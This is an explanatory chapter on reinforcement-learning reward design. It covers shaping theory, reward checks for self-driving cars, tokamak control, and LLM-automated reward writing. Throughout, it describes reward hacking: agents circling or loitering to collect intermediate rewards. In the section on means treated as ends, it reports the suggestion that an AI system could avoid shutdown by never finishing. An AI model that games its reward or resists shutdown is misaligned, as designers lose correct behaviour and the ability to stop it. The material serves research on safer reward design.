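A correct reward, like a correct formula, can give a learner too little guidance. Suppose the delivery robot must pass ten junctions to reach the office, each with three doors, and a wrong door ends the attempt. The designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for reaching the office and 0 otherwise. This reward is *sparse*, meaning that it arrives only at rare events such as success. It specifies the task exactly, but a robot that picks doors at random succeeds about once in 59,000 attempts. If the robot's Q-values start at zero, Q-learning changes none of them before the first success.

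A planner with a map doesn't have this difficulty, because value iteration carries the office's reward back towards the dock by one junction per round. A learner has to reach the office before it can learn that there is a reward there. A *dense* reward, which arrives on most steps, would help. If each correct door also gave a reward, the robot would need roughly three tries per junction, or thirty in all.

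Abel and colleagues describe the reward in reinforcement learning as both defining the task and leaving "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. These two roles can conflict. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) distinguishes rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with what the designer wants from well-aligned rewards that are hard to optimise, such as a yes-or-no signal for whether a robot has finished a job.

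### Reward and fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave each role its own function. The designer judges the agent by a *fitness* function F, which scores its whole history of behaviour. The agent learns from a reward r, which may differ from F. The *optimal reward problem* is to find

r∗ = arg maxᵣ E[ F(h(r, e)) ]

Here h(r, e) is the history the agent produces when it learns from r in environment e. The expectation is over the environments the agent might face and chance events within each, and r ranges over a set of candidate rewards.

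For the robot, F might be the number of parcels it delivers in its first month. A reward of 1 per delivery matches F, but a robot learning from it could wander all month and deliver nothing. If adding a reward for reaching new junctions leads to 200 deliveries, the combined reward is better by this definition, even though reaching junctions does not itself count toward F. Singh and colleagues found that many rewards can outperform the natural one for a task, even in simple problems. They compare fitness to an animal's reproductive success, which evolution promotes through more immediate rewards such as food.

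An agent with unlimited experience and a perfect optimiser would not need a separate reward. The best r therefore depends on the learner as well as the task, so a reward that works for one algorithm may not work for another. The designer still has to choose the score F, as with the automated tuning of Q and R. If F ignores close encounters, the search for r will not discourage them.

### Paying for progress

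An obvious way to guide the robot is to reward it for getting closer to its goal. Suppose it starts 5 metres away and moves one metre per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the run, and 1 for each metre it moves closer. There is no penalty for moving away.

Going straight to the goal earns five progress rewards and the arrival reward:

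1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ + 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 14.5

Stepping forward and back for ever earns 1 on every second step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

The robot earns more reward by never arriving. Raising the arrival reward from 10 to 50 would make arrival the best policy at this discount factor, but at γ = 0.999 the robot could get a return of about 500 by stepping back and forth, more than it would get by arriving. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) attribute many failures of this kind to designers who misjudge how small rewards add up.

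In the best-known early case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent was meant to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent was rewarded for driving towards the goal and not punished for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Like stepping forward and back, riding in a circle earns reward on the half that approaches the goal and incurs no penalty on the other half.

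### The shaping theorem

Randløv and Alstrøm were using *shaping*, which means adding rewards to guide learning without meaning to change the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state, and adds to the reward for every move from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

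Now take any trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted extra rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After T steps only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the run ends in a state with zero potential, the first term is also zero. Either way, the trajectory gains −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where it started. Every policy's value from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same and nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

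For the robot, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Then Φ(s₀) = −5, and both behaviours gain 5 from shaping.

| Reward | Going to the goal | Forward and back for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on arrival | 9.6 | 0 |
| 10 on arrival, plus 1 per metre gained | 14.5 | 50.3 |
| 10 on arrival, plus potential-based shaping | 14.6 | 5.0 |

The first step forward now earns 1.04, and the step back earns −0.95. Standing still at 5 metres earns 0.05 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 5 over an endless run. The robot gains the same 5 by arriving, so this reward can't make standing still the best choice.

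Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form might change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced well-known shaping failures to such rewards.

### Conditions on the theorem

The proof relies on the potential being zero wherever a run can end. Suppose the robot may instead leave its parcel at a reception desk 2 metres away, also for a reward of 10, and the desk is 4 metres from the office. Reception should be the better choice because it is quicker, with a return of 9.9 against 9.6 for the office. But if Φ remains at −4 there, shaping adds only 1.1 to the return for reception and 5 to the return for the office, which makes the office better by 14.6 to 11.0. If Φ is set to zero for a finished delivery at either place, shaping adds 5 to both returns.

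The shaping term must also use the agent's own discount factor. Using Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for an agent with γ = 0.99 adds an extra reward of 0.01 × Φ(s′) per step. With the distance potential, this subtracts 0.01 from the robot's reward at each step for every metre still to go. That hardly matters on a 5-metre trip, but if two routes are equally fast, it favours the one that stays closer to the office.

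Without discounting, γᵀ no longer shrinks, so the proof works only if every run ends. Klassen's slides therefore assume that every policy eventually reaches a final state with no further reward.

### Finding a useful potential

Under the theorem, a bad potential can't change the optimal policy, but the designer still has to find a good one. The ideal choice is V∗, the highest value achievable from each state, though a designer who already knew V∗ would not need to train the robot. When the only reward is 10 on arrival, the robot's V∗ is 9.6 at 5 metres and 10 at 1 metre. With Φ = V∗, every correct step earns exactly 0, and a step back from 5 metres immediately earns −0.19. The robot can then learn the best action in each state by looking one step ahead.

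In practice the designer estimates it. Klassen describes experiments by Ng and colleagues, including one on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent should make roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they set Φ to minus the distance to the goal in squares, divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential. In another grid, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, their estimate depended on how many flags it had already collected.

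Such estimates are harder to make in a real building. Suppose the office is 5 metres away behind a glass wall, and the only way in is a 40-metre corridor that first leads away from it. Straight-line distance is an admissible heuristic for A*, but here it penalises the robot for entering the corridor. The corridor is still the best route, but the robot may try to get through the glass many times before it learns this. If the designer stops training early, the theorem does not cover the policy the robot has reached.

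Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s) in each state. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about value, which experience can correct, though a poor guess slows learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, on robot locomotion, describes earlier work in which a simulated two-legged robot learned faster with potentials based on reference movements, but the gain depended strongly on the quality of the references.

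### Means treated as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small reward for a useful intermediate step can be enough to produce the worst possible behaviour. Its example has three states, which we can apply to the delivery robot. The robot first waits for a parcel, which takes 100 steps on average and earns 0. It then stands at the office door with the parcel and receives a reward of −1 per step because it blocks the way. Handing over the parcel earns 100 and sends the robot back to wait for the next one.

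A robot that hands over each parcel promptly earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer, knowing that the robot must reach the door to deliver, gives it 5 per step for being there. Standing at the door forever then earns 5 per step, whereas delivering earns 1.03. The robot therefore never hands over the parcel, and by the original reward it scores −1 per step, the lowest average possible. Any reward at the door above 0.99 per step, about 1% of the reward for a delivery, has this effect.

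Marklund and colleagues call the general error conflation. Up to scale and a constant, the stated reward is

(1 − β)r + βV∗

where r is the intended reward, V∗ here measures how much better than average the future looks from each state, and β is between 0 and 1. They prove that, however small β is, the best policy for the stated reward stays at the door if deliveries are valuable enough and parcels rare enough. Two features make an environment vulnerable: the agent can't return often to the states with high reward, and it can stay in or return easily to states that merely lead to them.

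V∗ is harmful as a reward here, yet it is the ideal potential in the shaping theorem. The robot receives a reward for every step it spends at the door, whereas a potential adds only the change in its value when the robot arrives and subtracts it when the robot leaves. Without discounting, the robot earns nothing from a potential by standing still. This protection depends on keeping the exact form of the shaping term. Adding the potential V∗ turns the reward for each action into its *advantage*, the amount by which the action's value falls short of the best action's. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and colleagues in which agents performed poorly when a learned reward only approximated the advantage.

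The theorem about conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition to be too strict for real systems, but they find similar behaviour in video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained by other researchers on a learned reward had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. It stayed on the top rung indefinitely because it kept receiving reward there. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI system could avoid shutdown for the same reason. If its designer wants it to shut down and it receives reward for steps towards shutdown, it can get more reward by never finishing.

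### Reward design for a tokamak

A tokamak is a fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, in a ring-shaped chamber. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues trained controllers for TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Each controller reads 92 measurements and commands 19 coil circuits 10,000 times a second. It learns in a simulator, where its reward depends partly on how far the edge of the plasma is from a target shape.

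The reward for shape uses two reference errors, "good" and "bad":

reward = 2 / (1 + 19ᶻ), where z = (error − good) / (bad − good)

The reward reaches its maximum of 1 at the good error and is 0.1 at the bad error. Tracey and colleagues compared a loose version, where the good and bad errors were 0.5 and 5 cm, with a narrow one, where they were 0 and 2.5 cm.

| Shape error | Loose reward | Narrow reward |
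|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 cm | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2 cm | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |

The loose reward provides no incentive for a controller to reduce its error below half a centimetre. The narrow reward does provide one, but it is almost flat near 5 cm, so a learner that starts there receives nearly the same reward for better and worse attempts.

Both effects appeared in simulation. In an easy task, where the plasma started in the target shape and only had to stay there, the narrow reward reduced the average shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. A reward that began loose and gradually narrowed reduced it only to 0.49 cm, perhaps because the learner's value estimates lagged behind the changing reward.

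In a harder task, the controller had to form two X-points, places where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma falls to zero, and bring them together. For this task, Tracey and colleagues narrowed the reward for X-point position. Each result is an average over five training runs.

| Training | X-point error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Loose reward | 0.67 cm | 1.12 cm |
| Loose reward, trained for longer | 0.54 cm | 0.72 cm |
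| Loose reward, then narrow | 0.29 cm | 0.85 cm |
| Narrow reward from the start | 1.20 cm | 4.54 cm |

The narrow reward worked well only after the controller had learned from the loose reward roughly where the X-points should go. A controller trained on the narrow reward from the start usually failed to bring the second X-point into position, but results varied widely, so an occasional run might succeed.

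These adjustments don't have the potential-based form, though Tracey and colleagues call them reward shaping. They argue that many choices of the two references should in theory be roughly equivalent, because a smaller error never scores lower. That is true at a single moment, but the choice can change which controller scores higher over a whole run. Suppose one controller's error is always 1 cm, and another's is 0 half the time and 2 cm the other half. The steady controller scores higher under the loose reward, by 0.84 to 0.77 per step, but the unsteady one scores higher under the narrow reward, by 0.59 to 0.47. Narrowing the reward can therefore change the task as well as how hard it is to learn.

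The rule for combining shape with other aims also matters. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), a paper about a tokamak in San Diego, uses a weighted average that gives the most weight to the worst component. With two components at 0.9 and 0.1, this average is 0.114. If the better component improves to 1, the average falls to 0.110 because the rule then gives that component even less weight. Emphasizing the worst component can therefore create a small, unintended penalty for improving the other.

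Some methods help an agent learn without changing the reward. Tracey and colleagues split a long task into three parts and let some simulated runs begin at the start of each part. Training then reached a score of 96 out of 100 in about 10 hours instead of 40. They had worried that the controller would exploit the way coil currents reset between parts, but saw no sign of this. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026), a later study on DIII-D, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues gave the network that estimates values during training extra information about the plasma, which improved its estimates.

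Results on the real TCV machine were mixed. In the easy task, the controller trained with the narrow reward had about half the error of the one trained with the loose reward in simulation (0.18 cm against 0.35 cm), but a larger error on the machine (0.86 cm against 0.70 cm). Tracey and colleagues suggest that the narrow-reward controller was less robust to an electrical resistance near the edge of the range used in training. In the harder task, the X-point error averaged 1.74 cm, compared with 3.66 cm for an earlier controller, until the plasma became unstable. The controller lost the plasma 0.58 seconds after taking over.

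## Testing and revising a reward function

Tracey and colleagues trained controllers on both their loose and narrow rewards and learned how the two differed. Finding mistakes this way takes a lot of resources and reveals only those that appear in runs somebody watches. A designer can find many others by hand before training starts.

### Eight checks on paper

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. It examines 10 of the papers closely, usually with help from their authors. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward function is flawed, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

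| Check | What the designer asks | Finding or example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving rather than its results, with no guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and none of the 8 examined closely discussed a guarantee |
| 2. Preference order | Does the reward rank two trips as people would? | 7 of 9 reward functions ranked a crash above staying parked |
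| 3. Accepted risk | At what crash rate does driving score the same as staying parked? | None of 9 demanded safer driving than that of a drunk US driver aged 16 or 17 |
| 4. Loopholes | Does a trained policy's bad habit earn it reward? | No disasters, but one racing car always tried to stay in the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Does something that people care about have no term? | Passenger comfort |
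| 6. Double counting | Do two terms charge for the same outcome? | A crash penalty and a penalty for repair costs |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designer tune the reward until the agent behaved well? | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | Does the write-up give the reward, discount factor, step length and conditions that end a run? | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

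The first check is for shaping that is neither potential-based nor otherwise guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. One paper's reward function, for example, penalises lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked, but a reward for progress can easily score the crash higher. If a car earns 1 for every 100 metres and loses 10 for a crash, then crashing halfway through a 4-kilometre trip scores 20 − 10 = 10, and staying parked scores 0.

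Penalties for delay can have the same effect. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a car stuck behind an obstacle may score higher by hitting it than by waiting. Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point per second and 200 points for a collision, which ends the run, and a trolley will block the corridor for five minutes. The robot would lose at least 300 points by waiting, so it scores higher by ramming the trolley.

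Their review also bears on the fifth check. The simplest crash penalties ignore severity, so a minor bump at low speed gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. One remedy is a penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed. Nine of the papers they reviewed used reward functions with no term for comfort.

### How much risk a penalty accepts

The third check needs a short calculation. Suppose a car earns 1 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −C for a crash, and crashes with probability q. Driving then has an expected return of (1 − q) − qC, which is above zero whenever

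q < 1 / (1 + C)

If the crash penalty C is 100 times the reward for success, driving is better than staying parked at any crash rate below 1 in 101. A designer who would accept only one crash in a million trips needs a much larger penalty, with C set to 999,999.

Knox and colleagues convert the break-even rate into distance to compare it with human driving. If every crash happens halfway through a trip, the car breaks even at C + 0.5 trip lengths per crash. With C = 100, that is 1,005 kilometres for 10-kilometre trips and about 100 kilometres for 1-kilometre trips. A car making the shorter trips can therefore crash ten times as often per kilometre and still break even under the same penalty.

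Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have rated a car as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenage driver. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, based on collisions reported to the police and an assumed 37-fold increase in risk from alcohol, and one of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game. But the estimate would have to be off by a factor of 2,000 for even the strictest of the other eight reward functions to set the limit at a drunk teenager's crash rate.

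The calculation ignores discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training and which can change the answer considerably. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 300 and an arrival at step 600, an agent facing a crash penalty of 100 would accept about one crash in 2,000 trips, because discounting shrinks the later arrival reward more than the earlier crash penalty. A designer should therefore repeat the check with the learner's discount factor.

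One objection is that a realistic crash penalty would stop the agent from learning. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so staying parked would earn it more reward than driving, and it would never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The small penalty is a temporary training aid, and the reward that defines the task stays fixed.

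### Comparing rewards without training

Two reward functions can differ in scale, or by a potential-based shaping term, and still have the same best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced a measure that ignores both differences, the EPIC distance (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021). It first replaces each reward R with a standard version:

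R̃(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here A, S and S′ are an action and two states drawn at random from fixed distributions. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the expectation cancels it, apart from a constant. The second step takes a sample of transitions, computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions, and converts it to a distance:

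D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposites.

The result depends on which transitions are in the sample. Two rewards for the delivery robot might both subtract 1 per second, but one has c = 100 for each close encounter and the other has c = 1,000. If the sample contains only steps before delivery, the −1 is the same on every step, and the rewards differ only in the scale of the penalty. A correlation ignores both constants and scale, so the EPIC distance is zero, even though the first reward sends the robot through the lobby and the second sends it through the service corridor. The distance is above zero only if the sample also includes steps after delivery, when neither reward subtracts 1 per second. Shaping had a similar problem with the states where a run can end.

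EPIC also needs a second, trusted reward for comparison. A reward's closeness to a trusted one may be a poor predictor of how well an agent will learn from it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between machine-written rewards and the reward supplied with each of 14 simulated robot tasks. The rank correlation between this distance and the trained policy's performance was −0.08 on one group of tasks and 0.08 on the other.

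If there is no trusted reward, the designer can ask people instead. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how far a reward and its discount factor rank trajectories as a person does. The person need not rank every pair. In the notation of *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), the coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

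where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward scores as ties, and Y₀ those that only the person does. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose a building manager, who would accept 1,000 seconds of delay to prevent one encounter, ranks four deliveries.

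| Delivery | Manager's rank | Return with c = 100 | Return with c = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds, no encounter | 1 | −40 | −40 |
| 70 seconds, no encounter | 2 | −70 | −70 |
| 200 seconds, no encounter | 3 | −200 | −200 |
| 40 seconds, one encounter | 4 | −140 | −240 |

With c = 100, the reward gets one of the six pairs wrong, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With c = 200, it gets all six right and the coefficient is 1. But 200 is still far too low, and the robot still goes through the lobby, because the two routes tie at c = 300. These four deliveries show only whether c is above 160.

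The coefficient can also compare distributions over trajectories, so the designer could ask the manager a better question, such as whether to take the corridor or a lobby crossing with a 0.1 chance of an encounter. The manager prefers the corridor, but a reward with c = 200 gives the corridor −70 and the lobby −60. Adding this pair lowers the coefficient to 5/7, or 0.71. The coefficient counts this mistake no more heavily than one about a few seconds' delay, so a designer should look at the pairs on which the manager and the reward disagree as well as at the score.

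### Rewards that suit only one learner

After these checks, the designer trains an agent, watches what it does and changes the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. Booth and colleagues wanted to know whether this process produces a good reward for the task or only one that suits the learner being trained.

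In a small game called Hungry Thirsty, an agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 on every step. The true score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A designer writes the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

They trained agents on thousands of such rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents collected during training. They then changed one thing about the learner and ranked the rewards again. If the change made no difference, the correlation between the two rankings would be 1.

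| What changed | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 5,196 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Learning rate | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

Knowing which reward functions worked best for one learner barely helped predict which would work best for another. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it spent about 94,000 steps without hunger with a discount factor of 0.8, and about 12,600 with a discount factor of 0.99.

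The results for the discount factor are hard to interpret because changing γ also changes the objective. Changing the learning rate affects only how fast estimates move, not the objective, and the correlation for it was just as low. The true score includes the early part of training, so a reward can rank highly by speeding up learning as well as by leading to a good final policy. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the true score itself, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

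### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning design a reward for the same game. The participants, from four US research universities, were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. The study offered a $10 bonus for the ten best agents.

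All the available algorithms could have learned from the true score, yet 97% of the participants added shaping. The researchers computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward and compared its true score with the best achievable. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed this test when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The best policy for each of the other 16 wasn't the behaviour the participant wanted, even though the participants had only four numbers to choose.

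The main cause was that people judged each step on its own, while the optimiser adds up rewards across steps. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward was 1 for neither, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for both. Each number may be a reasonable rating of a single state, but an agent can collect 0.3 step after step by staying at the water and drinking. If it sets off for food nine steps away, it has less than a 40% chance of arriving before thirst returns, and if thirst returns first, it loses 1 per step on the way back to the water. The best policy is therefore to keep drinking and never eat, which is the same problem that arises from rewarding the delivery robot for standing at the office door.

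83% of the participants weighed states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. A one-hour study of one small game can't show how often professionals make this mistake on months-long projects. But the game was easier than most real tasks, and the participants knew exactly what the true score was.

The study also found that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their rewards, but this finding is less convincing because the criterion was easy to meet. A reward counted as overfitted if any of the same participant's earlier attempts did much better with any one of three standard algorithms, and participants had tried about four rewards each.

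Booth and colleagues recommend keeping two rewards, as in the optimal reward problem. The first defines the task and is used to evaluate every agent, while the second can be tuned freely to suit a particular algorithm. Knox and colleagues allow changes to the first reward only when the designer has learned something new about which outcomes matter by watching an agent.

To test whether the reward causes an odd habit, they suggest a comparison like the earlier one between the lobby and the corridor. The designer edits a recorded run just enough to remove the habit, then calculates the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward encourages the habit.

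### Automating the loop

Since 2023, researchers have handed much of this work to large language models (LLMs), which can write a reward function as computer code. The best-known system is Eureka, which Ma and colleagues presented in 2024. It works in rounds:

1. An LLM reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes a batch of reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
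3. A fitness function scores the trained policies, and Eureka keeps the reward that produced the best one.
4. The LLM receives the score and a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes new versions.

The candidate reward functions vary greatly in how well they work. In one round of eight candidates for training a simulated robot arm to press a button, the best led to a success rate of 89% and the worst to 0%.

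*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on most of its tasks, but notes that a person still has to supply the fitness function, so Eureka cannot determine what counts as good performance. The fitness function is F in the optimal reward problem, and an LLM now searches for r.

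Later systems get the judgement from other sources. Text2Reward can take written comments from a person who watches the robot, REvolve uses people's preferences between videos, and RDA uses a vision-language model to rate frames from each run. CARD automates the second check by testing, before it trains on a new reward, whether the reward ranks stored successful runs above failed ones. Cardenoso and Caarls have an LLM write the performance measure itself from a description of the task. This saves a person some work, but an error in that measure would misdirect the whole search. They also found that the average candidate reward fails, so a designer needs several runs to find a good one.

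Comparing such systems is hard because each team uses its own tasks, models and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) presents BIRD, a benchmark that holds these fixed, and compares six published methods on simulated robots. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came behind RDA on the fourth. No other method was consistently ahead of the rest.

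They also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most of its own reward;
- summarising the feedback to the LLM;
- using task success as the fitness score;
- showing the LLM the last four turns of its history.

Testing 30 choices at once makes a lucky result fairly likely, so perhaps not all four would hold up elsewhere. The third is also unsurprising, because the benchmark measures task success on the six robot-arm tasks in the test. But most of the other 26 had looked promising to somebody, and several were the authors' own ideas. People who automate reward revision also seem to have unreliable intuitions about how to do it.

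Further rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. The paper suggests this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Revision also did not bring the rewards closer to the ones supplied with the tasks. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average EPIC distance between the two rose slightly over five rounds for every method measured.

### What a high score can miss

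BIRD also reports ratings by two of its authors, who watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated whether the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, its naturalness, meaning whether it had done the task in the way they expected. Their ratings of task completion matched the benchmark scores well for robot arms, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but poorly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). One policy for scratching a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the reward supplied with the task (the *reference reward*), but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

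Of 67 learned humanoid policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and two raters, both authors, judged all 9 unnatural. Their ratings don't show how often high-reward policies move unnaturally in general, or what the public would think of the movements. Nine policies from two tasks are also too few and too similar to justify reporting a percentage.

However, even a small sample is enough to show that a humanoid can score well on these rewards without walking or crawling as a person would. Two hand-scripted policies confirmed this. One hopped while facing backwards, the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the learned policies. A quirk of the learning algorithm therefore can't explain the high scores.

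The raters gave the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of 73 humanoid ratings, so the policies that earned little reward looked just as odd as those that earned more. The ratings therefore don't show that pursuing the reward made the robots move strangely, but the nine policies do show that the reward doesn't distinguish natural from unnatural movement.

Replacing the human raters with a model doesn't yet solve this. On policies with high benchmark scores, a vision-language model's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people's ratings differed by about 0.23. A method that relies on such a judge gets weaker guidance as its policies improve, although some of the disagreement may come from errors in the benchmark.

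### Diagnosing rewards on sparse tasks

A designer can't tell from a poor score what to change. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found two common faults in rewards that an LLM had written for sparse tasks, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal on a grid.

The first, which they call reward flooding, occurs when small rewards on many steps add up to outweigh the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps were worth as much as a reward of 1. The agent walked in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. In the second, the LLM misunderstood the simulator, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. These errors disappeared when the prompt described the simulator fully. A rarer fault was a bonus too small to guide the agent.

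Wang and colleagues then built a system that trains an agent briefly, looks for signs of these faults and asks the LLM to revise the reward. For example, the system warns of reward hacking if the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time. The table gives success rates on two of the tasks, averaged over about ten runs each.

| Source of the added reward | Key and door, 8×8 grid | Key in a corridor |
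|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| A human designer | 100% | 29.2% |
| One attempt by an LLM | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revision using only the success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision using those numbers and a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision using the numbers, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The last row supports the warnings less strongly than it appears to, because the list of faults accounts for much of the gain and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave the LLM the full description and the list of faults for its first attempt. They tried three LLMs on both tasks, and after correction for multiple comparisons, revision made no statistically significant difference in any of the six cases. A designer who uses an LLM might therefore gain most by telling it about common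 faults at the start. But Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, found that an LLM often wrote a poorly aligned reward even from a very detailed description of the intended one.

Added rewards also hurt performance on some tasks. On a grid where the agent had to get past lava, it succeeded 64.4% of the time with no added reward, 38.2% with the LLM's first reward and 54.4% with a revised one. Training one agent on the task reward alone is worthwhile because it shows whether the additions help.

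The automatic warnings can be wrong. On two simulated running tasks, the agent earns reward for moving forward and never formally succeeds, so its success rate is always zero. The system therefore warned of reward hacking in every round, and the LLM responded by removing parts of the reward that had been working. When Wang and colleagues replaced the test with one that tracked whether returns rose or fell, the false warnings stopped, but the results did not clearly improve. For the one-legged hopper, training longer on the original reward worked better than either version of the system, with an average return of 882 against 525 and 472.

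## What optimisation does to an incomplete objective

Longer training helped the one-legged hopper. But when a reward leaves out something the designer cares about, more training can improve the behaviour at first and then make it worse.

Suppose the delivery robot has 10 units of effort to divide between speed, x, and care, y. The designer wants both, with diminishing returns on each, so the intended value is √x + √y. The stated value omits care, so it is √x.

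| Speed x | Care y | Stated value | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Up to x = 5, the stated and intended values rise together, so a designer who watched only this stretch would conclude that the objective works. Most of the later loss in the intended value comes from moving the last unit of effort from care to speed, which adds 0.16 to the stated value and subtracts 0.84 from the intended one. An optimiser that reaches 95% of the best stated value stops near x = 9, where the intended value is about the same as at x = 1. An optimiser that reaches the maximum stated value goes to x = 10, where the robot puts no effort into care.

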